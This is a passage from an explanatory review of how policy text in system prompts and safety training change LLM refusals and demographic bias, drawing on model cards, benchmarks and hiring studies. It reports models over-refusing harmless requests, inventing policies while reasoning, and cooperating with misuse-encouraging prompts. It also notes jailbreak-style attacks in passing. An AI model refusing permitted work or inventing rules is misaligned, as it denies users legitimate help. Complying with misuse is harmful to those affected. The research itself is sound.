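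The prompts are also simpler than most policy text in real products. Each states one priority in a few sentences, without the categories and examples that an operator might add. The optimised instructions in *The Safety Operator* raised discriminability a little, so wording can matter, but ordinary rewording probably won't have the same effect.

### xAI's claim of more precise refusals

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) makes a more optimistic claim. xAI put a short refusal policy in Grok 4's system prompt. It tells the model to decline requests that show clear intent to cause severe, imminent harm to others, such as violent crime, child sexual exploitation, fraud and hacking, with special emphasis on chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber weapons. According to xAI, the model reasons explicitly about this text, refuses "far more harmful requests", and becomes more precise because it refuses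 only where the intent to harm is clear. In the terms above, the policy would have lowered c and raised d′ at once.

With its safeguards, Grok 4 answered 0% of the harmful requests in xAI's test, rounded to the nearest percentage point, and at most 1% when the requests included an attack meant to defeat the refusal. xAI gives no rate without the policy, so the size of the improvement is unknown. It also gives no rate for harmless requests, which it would need to support the claim about precision.

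xAI had described the test behind the 0% as covering thousands of requests in six languages, but its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published that November, disclosed that a settings error had limited the earlier cards' results to the English requests. On the full set, Grok 4.1 answered 7% of harmful requests when it reasoned first and 5% when it didn't. *Grok 4*, the model's page in Microsoft's Azure catalogue, reports that Microsoft's tests found Grok 4 less aligned than other models in the catalogue, with a higher risk of harmful content. Different test requests or a different system prompt could explain the contrast with xAI's figures.

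By 2026, xAI was relying more on training. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) describes training the model on examples that reason about the refusal policy, followed by reinforcement learning on both harmful and harmless requests. The model answered 0% of harmful requests on the multilingual test. But xAI also found that, as a side effect of obeying system prompts better, the model cooperated more often when those prompts encouraged misuse. In tests with xAI's auditing tool, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32% of such cases, compared with 20% for Grok 4.1 and 16% for Grok 4.

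xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) describes the system prompt as one of several safeguards. Training teaches the model to refuse, filters block some kinds of request on some products, and the prompt encourages honesty and discourages refusals of harmless or hypothetical questions. In effect, the prompt now serves partly to raise the threshold for refusal that training has lowered. Grok 4.6 answered 0.93% of harmful requests in a general test. In a separate test on hacking, it complied with 6.9% of harmful or dual-use requests and refused none of the harmless ones. The Grok 4 card lacked this last pair of figures, but they measure all the safeguards together, and xAI doesn't report a test of the prompt alone.

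Even if xAI's claim about Grok 4 is correct, it needn't contradict the larger study. xAI judged precision by its own policy, but HarmBench uses a different standard. It counts requests for copyrighted text as harmful, whereas a policy limited to severe, imminent harm gives the model no reason to refuse them. A model that followed xAI's policy perfectly would therefore fail to refuse many of HarmBench's harmful requests and get a lower d′.

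### Does reasoning explain the difference?

Gupta and Tanwisuth could easily have missed an effect that depends on reasoning, because they switched reasoning off for one open model, Qwen 3.6, and set it to low for the three frontier models. Two models trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 had the lowest discriminability, at 1.0 and 1.2, but the limit of 512 tokens per reply may have cut off some of their reasoning before they reached an answer.

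xAI's own results don't give reasoning much credit. The company repeated its claim about precision in xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), where the ordinary version and one marked "nr", apparently for "non-reasoning", both answered 0% of harmful requests. Grok 4.1 was slightly worse with reasoning than without it. On a test of harmful tasks for agents the gap was wider, at 14% of tasks completed with reasoning and 4% without.

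The best evidence that reasoning helps comes from harder cases, where the harmful purpose is unstated and the model has to infer it from scattered information. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) studied such inputs in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* When they raised the reasoning effort of GPT-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, from low to medium to high, the share of replies that avoided fully serving the harmful purpose rose from 27% to 65% to 80%. Going from medium to high effort more than doubled the length of the reasoning.

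This may be because the model often misses a harmful purpose when it reasons less. In its written reasoning, a smaller version, GPT-oss-20b, failed to recognise the harmful purpose in 73% of cases at low effort, compared with 13% at high effort. But Fu and colleagues did not measure over-refusal at each level of effort, so the extra reasoning may also have made the model more suspicious of harmless material.

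Their examples also show what can go wrong when a model reasons about a policy that isn't in its prompt. In one case involving a software attack, GPT-oss-20b at medium effort recalled a rule against helping with wrongdoing, concluded that the request was "not explicitly disallowed", and answered. At high effort, it generated several different versions of the rule, as if quoting from a document, and then refused.

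xAI met a similar problem with its coding model. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) describes a fixed reminder of the safety policy that goes before every conversation, both in training and in use. According to xAI, the reminder made the model much less likely to invent policies while reasoning, and reduced the amount of training it needed. This is a plausible way for policy text to improve precision, because a model can apply a rule more consistently when it can read the wording. xAI also says the combination of training and prompt left harmless requests unaffected, but again gives no figure.

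Reasoning may well help a model apply a policy when the harm isn't obvious, but nobody has yet isolated that effect. Isolating it would require testing one model on both harmful and harmless requests in four conditions: with and without the policy, each with and without reasoning.

### A safety prompt for harm that isn't stated

On these long inputs, Fu and colleagues also tested a system prompt that asked the model to consider the potential harm of the combined information before responding. To measure how much over-refusal the prompt caused, they used 100 sensitive but harmless questions, each at three context lengths. The d′ values are calculated here from the published rates.

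| Model | Safe replies, no prompt (%) | Safe replies, with prompt (%) | Over-refusal, no prompt (%) | Over-refusal, with prompt (%) | Approximate d′, no prompt → with prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-oss-20b | 68 | 97 | 4.7 | 11.7 | 2.1 → 3.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 76 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.0 → 2.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 99 | 2.3 | 13.3 | 2.8 → 3.4 |

The gains in safety are large, but over-refusal more than doubled for GPT-oss-20b and rose almost sixfold for GPT-5.2. GPT-4.1 improved on both safety and over-refusal, although its over-refusal fell by only about five replies out of 300, and it still gave fully harmful replies to 24% of the harmful inputs.

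Unlike most of the prompts in the larger study, this one seems to have raised discriminability as well as the readiness to refuse, probably because the models had not been checking for harm. When the same requests appeared openly, these three models avoided fully harmful replies 91% to 100% of the time, so they could already identify most of what they should refuse. An instruction to consider the combined information directs them to make that check. Such an instruction is less useful on HarmBench and XSTest, where the harm is mostly stated in the request itself.

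The d′ values are rough. Any reply that didn't receive the judge's highest harm score counted as "safe", so a "safe" reply could contain a warning and some harmful detail. The harmless questions also weren't the same kind of puzzle as the harmful inputs. A fairer test would scatter a harmless purpose through a long text in the same way and check whether the prompt makes models refuse it.

### Safety prompts for models that read images

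Results for models that work with images are much weaker. Shayegani and colleagues compared models' answers to harmful questions in words with their answers to the same questions by marking a place in the image. The questions included the drug-use example described earlier, questions that rest on stereotypes, and requests that could lead a robot to injure someone.

Of the two system prompts tested, the first tells the model not to help with requests that have a dangerous or unethical intent (or, for the stereotype questions, not to judge people by their appearance). The second adds that the model may return dummy coordinates if it wants to refuse, in case the required format had stopped it from refusing.

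Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved most on requests to mark a place. It refused 40% of the robot requests without a prompt, 66% with the first prompt and 73% with the second. Gemini 3.5 Flash refused 4%, 12% and 24% of the same requests. Qwen3-VL-8B reached only 11%, and VisionReasoner-7B refused fewer than 5% of requests of any type under every prompt. The format therefore explains at most some of the failures.

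When Qwen3-VL-8B answered in words, where coordinates were irrelevant, the second prompt unexpectedly made it worse at distinguishing harmful questions from harmless ones. The prompt raised its refusals of directly harmful questions from 78% to 98.5%, but also raised its refusals of comparable harmless questions from 0% to 43.7%. Its discriminability fell from roughly 3.7 to 2.3, a decline that an operator who measured only harmful answers would have missed.

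### Policy in the prompt or in the training

A developer can also train the model to follow a policy instead of putting it in the prompt, as Meta did with Llama 2's context distillation. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, trains the model to reason about the policy before it answers. xAI cites it as a model for its work on Grok 4.20. Both methods save prompt space, but changing the policy requires more training.

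Few studies test both approaches on the same model. Shayegani and colleagues did so by training two versions each of Qwen3-VL-8B and VisionReasoner-7B, one to refuse in words and the other to refuse with dummy coordinates. The table gives Qwen's results. Harmful refusals are averaged over the three types of request to mark a place, and over-refusal is averaged over five sets of harmless requests. The d′ values calculated from these averages are again only rough.

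| Condition | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Approximate d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No prompt, no extra training | 9.9 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| First safety prompt | 20.4 | 7.7 | 0.6 |
| Second safety prompt | 20.8 | 19.4 | 0.0 |
| Trained to refuse in words | 86.1 | 6.8 | 2.6 |
| Trained to refuse with dummy coordinates | 93.5 | 7.1 | 3.0 |

Training was far better on both measures. It raised VisionReasoner's refusal rate for harmful requests from about 3% to between 84% and 93%, while over-refusal was at most 1.4 points higher than with the prompts. The models stayed about as good at ordinary tasks that involve marking a place.

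This comparison favours training in some ways, because the prompts were only a few sentences long and models rarely refuse at all on this task. On an unfamiliar set of harmless questions, Qwen's over-refusal rose from 15.3% to 24.7% after training to refuse in words, so training increased over-refusal more on kinds of request it hadn't covered. The training also used examples of refusals and harmless answers rather than a written policy, so the comparison shows what extra training can do but doesn't directly test context distillation or deliberative alignment.

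To teach Qwen to refuse in words, the team trained it on 120 refusals, 1,400 answers to harmless requests, and ordinary tasks. When they left out the harmless requests, the model refused nearly every harmful request to mark a place, but it also refused every harmless one in the set about people. Fu and colleagues found a similar problem in two published versions of a small reasoning model with extra safety training. The model refused 1.6% of XSTest's harmless questions before that training, while the two trained versions refused 41.2% and 36.4%. Training can therefore lower the criterion for refusal as indiscriminately as a badly chosen prompt can.

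Safety training may also fail to carry over to new types of output. After training on safety examples that asked only for answers in words, Qwen refused more harmful questions of that kind in two of the three sets. However, it refused at most 3% of the requests to mark a place, fewer than before the training. A developer that adds a new type of output may need new safety examples for it. Claude's results suggest that a safety prompt can provide some protection in the meantime.

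Training and policy prompts can also support each other. For example, OpenAI's instruction-hierarchy training made GPT-5-Mini much better at following a safety policy in the system prompt, where the operator could still edit it.

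## Effects on biased answers

An instruction against bias should change how a model treats different groups without making it less willing to answer. A model can refuse a question about weapons, but a lender that asks it to assess a loan application needs a decision. The instruction may fail to remove the bias, or it may overcorrect and make the model favour a different group.

### Early successes in 2023

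Plain instructions looked very effective in two Anthropic studies. In one of them, *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023), Ganguli and colleagues gave BBQ's questions to models with up to 175 billion parameters. One condition added the sentence "Please ensure that your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes," and another also had the model reason before it answered. With both additions, the largest model's bias score fell by 84%. The benefit appeared only in models with about 22 billion parameters or more, so a model may need to be fairly capable to apply such an instruction.

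The team also asked the models whether a law professor should let a student into a course, changing only the student's race. With no instruction, the largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to admit Black students than white students. With the instruction and the reasoning step, it was 7 points more likely to admit them. With a moderate amount of training on human feedback, the instructed model treated the two groups equally, and with more training it favored Black students.

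*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested Claude 2 on 70 requests for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a mortgage, grant a work visa or make a job offer. Varying the age, gender and race of the person concerned gave 9,450 prompts. Claude 2 was more likely to answer yes for women and non-white people, and less likely for older people. Adding a reminder that discrimination is illegal, or that demographic traits must not influence the decision, brought most of these differences close to zero and otherwise left the decisions much the same.

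Both studies used long out-of-date models and short cases written for the research. Later studies used different cases, models and languages, and got much less consistent results.

### Stereotypes in completed questions

The 2024 study by Leidinger and Rogers measured demeaning content rather than decisions. Seven chat models each completed 2,052 questions such as "Why are older women", once with Mistral's default safety prompt and once without it. The table gives the regard score, where higher is better, and the number of replies that a classifier labelled toxic.

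| Model | Regard, no prompt | Regard, with prompt | Toxic replies, no prompt | Toxic replies, with prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 13B | 29.4 | 81.2 | 1 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 21.8 | 42.1 | 6 | 3 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 30.9 | 39.6 | 1 | 8 |
| Starling 7B | 40.9 | 47.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Zephyr 7B | 27.0 | 33.7 | 6 | 7 |
| Sailor 7B | 36.2 | 26.8 | 12 | 60 |
| Falcon 7B | 12.4 | 7.3 | 162 | 222 |

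The prompt improved regard in five models. Toxic replies rose in six, but in three of those by only one reply, which could easily be chance. The prompt clearly failed only in Sailor and Falcon, which got worse on both measures. Falcon's developers did not use a chat format in training, so the model may have treated the safety prompt as more text to continue.

Mistral's result is the most encouraging because the model answered more of the questions and did so more respectfully. With the prompt, its refusal rate fell from 62% to 45% by the count of stock phrases and from 37% to 24% by the classifier, yet its regard score nearly doubled. However, replies were at most 20 tokens long, so a model had little room to elaborate on a stereotype or correct one.

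Leidinger and Rogers found that questions about peoples and ethnicities drew the most toxic replies, and that stereotyping increased when a question combined two traits, as in "Asian women". Amazon's design and BELIEVE both use templates with one slot for one protected class, which don't address such combinations directly. BELIEVE's generated text helped with gender bias but not racial bias.

### Hiring decisions with realistic details

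The main challenge to the early results came from Karvonen and Marks (June 2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They asked models to screen real résumés for information technology jobs and answer yes or no on whether to interview the candidate. They changed only the names and pronouns on each résumé, to signal a Black or white, male or female candidate.

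Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias. The first was a short reminder that discrimination is illegal. The second was a warning from Tamkin's study against discriminating either against disadvantaged groups or in their favour. The third told the model to check its assessment for hidden assumptions, and the fourth was a long statement on equal opportunity.

The instructions appeared to work with a short prompt, as they had in 2023. Karvonen and Marks then added details that an employer's prompt might contain: the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture copied from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only candidates in about the top 10%.

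The table shows the interview rate for Black candidates minus the rate for white candidates with the same résumé, in points. The figures are averages over the four instructions, calculated from the published results. A negative figure means the model favoured white candidates.

| Model | Short prompt | With Meta's details | With Meta's details and internal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.2 | 8.9 | – |
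| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | – |
| GPT-4o | 1.2 | 6.6 | – |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.0 | 11.6 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5 | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.4 | 2.1 | −0.5 |

The gaps for gender were generally smaller and favoured women. With single instructions, the racial gap reached 15 points.

No instruction was reliably the best. With Mistral, Tamkin's warning left a gap of 4 points, while the other three instructions left gaps of 13 to 15. But with Gemini, the same warning left a gap of nearly 11 points, twice the gap left by the instruction about hidden assumptions. The models also favoured disadvantaged groups even when the second and fourth instructions explicitly told them not to.

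Meta's description of its culture includes passages on diversity, which might have explained the direction of the gap. Karvonen and Marks found gaps of similar size after deleting those passages, and gaps in the same direction with descriptions from General Motors and Palantir.

Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the decision gave mixed results. With Meta's details, the average racial gap almost vanished for Gemini but was still 3.9 points for GPT-4o. When the top-10% rule was added, the gap rose to 7.4 points for Gemini and 4.6 for GPT-4o.

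In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, but its explanations never mentioned either trait. For example, it accepted "Tamika Williams", saying her skills were transferable to the private sector, but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same military and technical experience, citing his lack of experience at a modern technology company. A check on the model's reply, such as the one in Amazon's design, would miss this bias because neither explanation is objectionable on its own, and the bias is visible only when the two are compared.

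### What the hiring test leaves open

Karvonen and Marks conclude that prompting is an unreliable defence. Their results support this but don't show that the instructions had no effect. Every prompt in the published tables includes one of the four instructions, so the gaps might have been larger without them.

The short prompt may also have made the instructions look more effective than they were. Models accepted most candidates in that test, and a model that accepts nearly everyone can't have a large gap. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates with the short prompt but only 40% with Meta's details, and it had the largest gap. Gemma 2 still accepted 80% with Meta's details and had the smallest. The extra details may therefore have exposed some existing bias by making the decisions closer.

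Almost any policy template tends to pass a fairness test made up of easy approvals and easy rejections, because those cases are too clear-cut for the person's group to change the outcome. The test needs borderline cases and the operator's actual prompt, including the text about the company that seems unrelated to fairness.

### Editing the model's representation of race and gender

The alternative that Karvonen and Marks propose doesn't ask the model to ignore race and gender. It removes much of the information about them from the model's internal calculations. At each layer of the network, the method works as follows:

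1. Run the model on texts that differ in the person's race, and average the layer's representations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each entry of the result by how much that entry normally varies, and scale the whole to length 1. This gives a direction $u$ that is associated with race.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along $u$, and take the midpoint, $b$.
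4. When the model reads a real résumé, move the representation of every token to that midpoint.

The team did the same for gender. For a representation $v$, the edited version is

$$v' = v - \sum_{d}\big(\langle v, u_d\rangle - b_d\big)\,u_d$$

where $d$ stands for race or gender and $\langle v, u_d\rangle$ is the position of $v$ along that direction. Suppose the averages for the two groups lie at 2 and 6. The midpoint is 4, so a token at 5.5 moves to 4, and so does a token at 2.5. The rest of the representation, which includes the candidate's skills, stays as it was.

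Editing nearly eliminated the average racial gap in all four open models (last column of the table). The team had calculated the directions from the short invented cases in Tamkin's dataset, but the method also worked on real résumés and a much longer prompt, where the instructions had failed.

Editing also reduced bias when the résumés indicated race only indirectly. In another test, they had no names but listed membership of a college's alumni network. Mistral and Gemma 3 12B each favoured graduates of Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those of Georgetown and Emory by 7.6 points. After editing, both models slightly favoured the Georgetown and Emory graduates, Mistral by about 1 point and Gemma 3 12B by about 2. Deleting names from applications, as many employers already do, would not have prevented the original gap.

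Editing also lowered scores on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, by less than half a point for two of the models, 1.1 points for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 points for Gemma 3 12B. With Meta's details in the prompt, editing raised the share of candidates that Gemma 3 12B accepted from 53.5% to 67%, so it changed how strict the model was as well as how fair. The near-zero gaps are averages, and with one of the four instructions Gemma 3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points.

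Companies also cannot edit the closed models they rent, such as the first three in the table. Karvonen and Marks tested only two racial groups and two genders, and a trait such as disability might not correspond to a single direction.

### English, Dutch and a request to be fair

Other recent tests do include a condition with no fairness instruction, so they can measure the instruction's effect. Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, worked with the Dutch agency for employment and social security. They translated Tamkin's 70 requests into Dutch, varied the person's age, gender and background, and reported results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

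The instructions were built from a few components. One required the answer to be identical regardless of traits such as age, name or race. Another stressed the consequences of a bad decision for the person's life, and a third gave the model the role of an expert in unbiased decisions. The longest version combined the equality rules and the role with steps to follow, starting with identifying the relevant facts.

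The longest version was the most consistent, reducing the gap between the most and least favoured groups by about 27% on average. The models could reply only "yes" or "no", so they couldn't write out the steps, and the instruction might work better where they can. The instructions together reduced the gap by 15% when the prompt stated the person's gender and background, but by only 9% when a name merely implied them. Real applications usually contain names, so the smaller figure is probably more relevant.

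This study also shows that including easy cases in an average can make bias look smaller. Over all 70 requests, with gender and background stated in Dutch, GPT-4o's probability of answering yes was 3.7 percentage points higher for people described as African-American than for those described as European-American. On the 10 requests where its answer was not almost certain, the difference was 19.5 points.

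Huijzer and Chen found very little bias when the models summarised the same requests instead of deciding on them. They removed the demographic words from the summaries and had a model decide again from each summary. The person's background and gender made no significant difference to these decisions. An operator may therefore need a fairness template for approving applications but not for summarising them.

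The most recent test covers newer models and groups that most benchmarks omit. Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026), in *RupeeBias*, asked nine models for advice on pay and prices in India's technology sector. The questions came from users who were identical except for one trait, such as caste, religion, disability or whether they lived in a city or a village. Each question appeared in English and in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The measure is the percentage difference between the amounts that a model gives to two users, $S_a$ and $S_b$:

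$$\Delta\% = \frac{|S_a - S_b|}{(S_a + S_b)/2}\times 100$$

If the model's estimates for two graduates are 1,000,000 and 1,200,000 rupees a year, the difference is 18%. Across all models and questions, the average difference was 20.2%.

For the questions about graduates' starting salaries, Nair and colleagues also tried adding one sentence to the system prompt: "Please ensure your response is fair and unbiased." The results varied by model and language:

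| Model | Effect in English | Effect in Hinglish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sarvam 105B | Average difference fell from 46.8% to 34.9% | Largest fall of any model |
| Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.4 | Clear improvement | Not singled out |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Slight improvement on a low starting point | One of the largest relative improvements |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Slight improvement on a low starting point | Still the least biased model |
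| DeepSeek V3.2 | Almost none (a slight increase) | Improved, but still highly biased |
| GLM 5.1 | Bias increased | Bias increased |

Choosing a better model mattered more than adding the sentence. Gemini 3 Flash without the instruction was less biased than Sarvam with it.

The sentence may have improved Sarvam's result simply by making the model's estimates steadier. The measure counts any difference between two users, whichever of them gets more. Over the whole benchmark, Sarvam's differences were large but inconsistent, so a group that came out ahead on one question often fell behind on the next. Claude Opus 4.7 had much smaller differences, but the same groups came out ahead more consistently, which could do more harm to a particular group over many conversations.

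It isn't clear why the instruction backfired on GLM 5.1, but one possible reason is that "fair" is ambiguous. A model could take it to mean giving everyone with the same degree the same figure, or giving a higher figure to people whom employers tend to underpay. An operator who wants the first could say so, although the hiring experiments show that even explicit wording may not be enough.

### Which groups do the models favour?

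In hiring, recent models often don't follow the pattern that many fairness instructions are written to address, in which a model copies human prejudice against women and minorities. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested 29 models on 177 occupations. Each model chose between two candidates 70,800 times. The résumés, generated from US labour-market data, stated each candidate's gender, race and whether they had a disability.

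The table compares results from the 20 instruction-tuned models with results from field experiments in which researchers sent fictional applications to human employers. Each figure is the difference in success rate between a candidate in the group and an otherwise identical candidate outside it.

| Candidate | Human employers (%) | Instruction-tuned models (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Female | +4 | +13 |
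| Black | −32 | +9 |
| Disabled | −41 | −6 |

Every instruction-tuned model favoured women, and all but two favoured Black candidates. The advantage for women was about as large as the advantage from an extra year of education.

The nine base models had much smaller preferences. In ten matched pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, tuning increased the advantage for women by 396% and for Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disability by 152%. These percentages are large because the base models hardly responded to anything on the résumé. Tuning also increased the weight of qualifications by 235% to 352%. The advantages for women and Black candidates therefore grew faster than the weight of qualifications, while the penalty for disability grew more slowly, so a disability counted for slightly less relative to grades after tuning.

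Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the safety-training data of Olmo 3, a model with public training data. Conversations that argue for the equal standing of disabled people were 34% less common than those about gender and 40% less common than those about race. These gaps fit the pattern in the results, but the team didn't retrain a model on different data to see whether the penalty would disappear.

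The main experiment used the same hiring prompt throughout, without a fairness instruction, so it shows the models' preferences but doesn't test whether policy text can correct them. These models already favor women and Black candidates, and an instruction not to disadvantage those groups could strengthen that preference. A similar instruction about disabled candidates would at least push against the models' existing bias.

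An operator can't assume the new pattern either. In the Indian salary and pricing questions, several models gave lower figures to users with an intellectual disability, but otherwise the favoured groups depended on the model. For instance, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave lower figures to women and non-binary people than to men, while Kimi K2.5 did the reverse. A model can also treat groups that share a label, such as "ethnic minority", in opposite ways. Huijzer and Chen found that GPT-3.5 favoured African-Americans but disadvantaged people of Turkish background, and they cite an earlier study in which GPT-4 rated the résumés of ethnic minorities lower.

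A symmetrical instruction forbids favouring any group, so the prompt writer doesn't have to guess the direction of the bias. But it suits some traits better than others. Wang and colleagues point out that US disability law emphasises reasonable accommodation, not just identical treatment. A model told to ignore disability might reject a candidate for an employment gap that medical treatment explains.

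### When a refusal passes for fairness

Some tests miss bias because they let the model avoid giving a definite answer. On BBQ's unanswerable questions, a model can get a perfect bias score by always choosing "unknown". In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) argue that treating such answers as evidence of fairness creates a false sense of security.

Researchers tested ten open models on questions about which of ten groups best fits a description, such as a promotable employee or a person likely to commit a crime. Many models usually refused to answer. Llama 2 13B, for example, gave a usable answer to only 18% of the questions. When the researchers got the models to answer the rest, all ten favoured some groups over others by more than chance would explain. Newer and larger models were not consistently fairer.

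Himelstein and colleagues show that refusing to answer doesn't remove a model's preference, but they don't show that the preference affects ordinary decisions. How much the preference matters depends on what the model is used for. If a model refuses to say which nationality commits the most crime, the user never receives the stereotype, so the refusal has worked. The questions also have no good answer, because they give no information about any individual, so a model that always picked the first group it retrieved would look biased.

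The hiring experiments make that seem more likely, since those models had to choose and treated groups differently. An operator can therefore learn little about a lending or hiring system from a fairness test that the model passes by declining to answer. Policy text that turns a stereotyped answer into "unknown" likewise improves the score on BBQ, but a loan officer who gets "unknown" for every applicant will make the decisions without the model or replace it.

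### Over-correction and Google's image tool

Some policy text aims for variety in the model's responses as well as equal treatment. Amazon's patented design allows for instructions that tell the model to represent several members of a protected class in a reply, such as both men and women. This can make sense for a list of example scientists, but less so when the facts determine who belongs in the answer.

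Google's chatbot Gemini became the best-known case of this in February 2024, soon after it began generating pictures of people. Users who asked for German soldiers from 1943 or the founders of the United States got pictures that included people whose race did not fit the history. Some also reported that Gemini refused to draw white people. Google paused this feature while it worked on the problem.

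Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president at Google, publicly gave two causes. Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. "Tuning" could mean training, added prompt text or both, so the case isn't a clean test of policy templates. But a template with the same rule and no exceptions would fail in the same way.

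Raghavan still defended the aim of showing a range of people, because people all over the world use the tool and someone who asks for a picture of a person walking a dog may well want to see more than one type of person. He thought the error was applying that aim to requests for a specific kind of person or a historical setting.

### What counts as unbiased?

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which cites pictures like Gemini's. It requires the language models that federal agencies buy to follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, includes prioritizing historical accuracy and objectivity. The second, ideological neutrality, says developers should not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's replies unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity,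 equity and inclusion as an example of such an ideology. The White House budget office issued guidance for agencies that December.

This view is strongest when a hidden instruction changes the answer to a factual question. A student who asks for a picture of a medieval pope and gets an invented one has learned something false, and can't tell that the company's text caused it. The same objection applies to BELIEVE's list of famous chess players, where a hidden request for diversity replaced three world champions. In hiring, giving someone an advantage because of race can also be illegal, whatever the motive.

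The opposing argument starts from requests that have no single correct answer. If someone asks for a story about a doctor, the model has to give the doctor particular characteristics. Without an instruction, it will follow the patterns in its training data, which may make nearly every doctor a man. That default is also a choice, even if nobody made it deliberately. Leidinger and Rogers argue that repeated stereotypes help justify the continued marginalisation of the groups concerned. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, objected that the order would pressure developers to abandon work on reducing bias, which would make models less accurate.

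For many requests the two sides needn't conflict. An operator can ask for demographic variety in stories and in examples where the user hasn't specified the people, omit that instruction for questions about history, and tell the model to treat all groups the same way in decisions about individuals. Choosing a template by the type of request could work better than putting one sentence about fairness in every prompt, provided that the classifier can distinguish a request for a story about a pope from a request for a list of popes.

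It is harder to decide whether a prediction is biased. Nair and colleagues count it as bias when a model tells two equally qualified graduates of different castes to expect different salaries. But they also cite research showing that caste gaps in pay persist in India after allowing for education and experience. A lower estimate for a Dalit graduate could therefore be more accurate, and someone who wants strictly factual answers might prefer it. Nair and colleagues object because people use such figures as a starting point when they negotiate, so a graduate given a lower estimate may ask for less, which would help produce the predicted gap.

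An operator can't resolve that disagreement with policy text, but it can be open about it. It could tell the model to base its salary figure only on qualifications and the job, and to explain documented pay gaps separately if the user asks about them. It could also publish the instruction, so that a buyer who disagrees with its idea of fairness can at least see what it is. The federal order allows vendors to meet its transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt.
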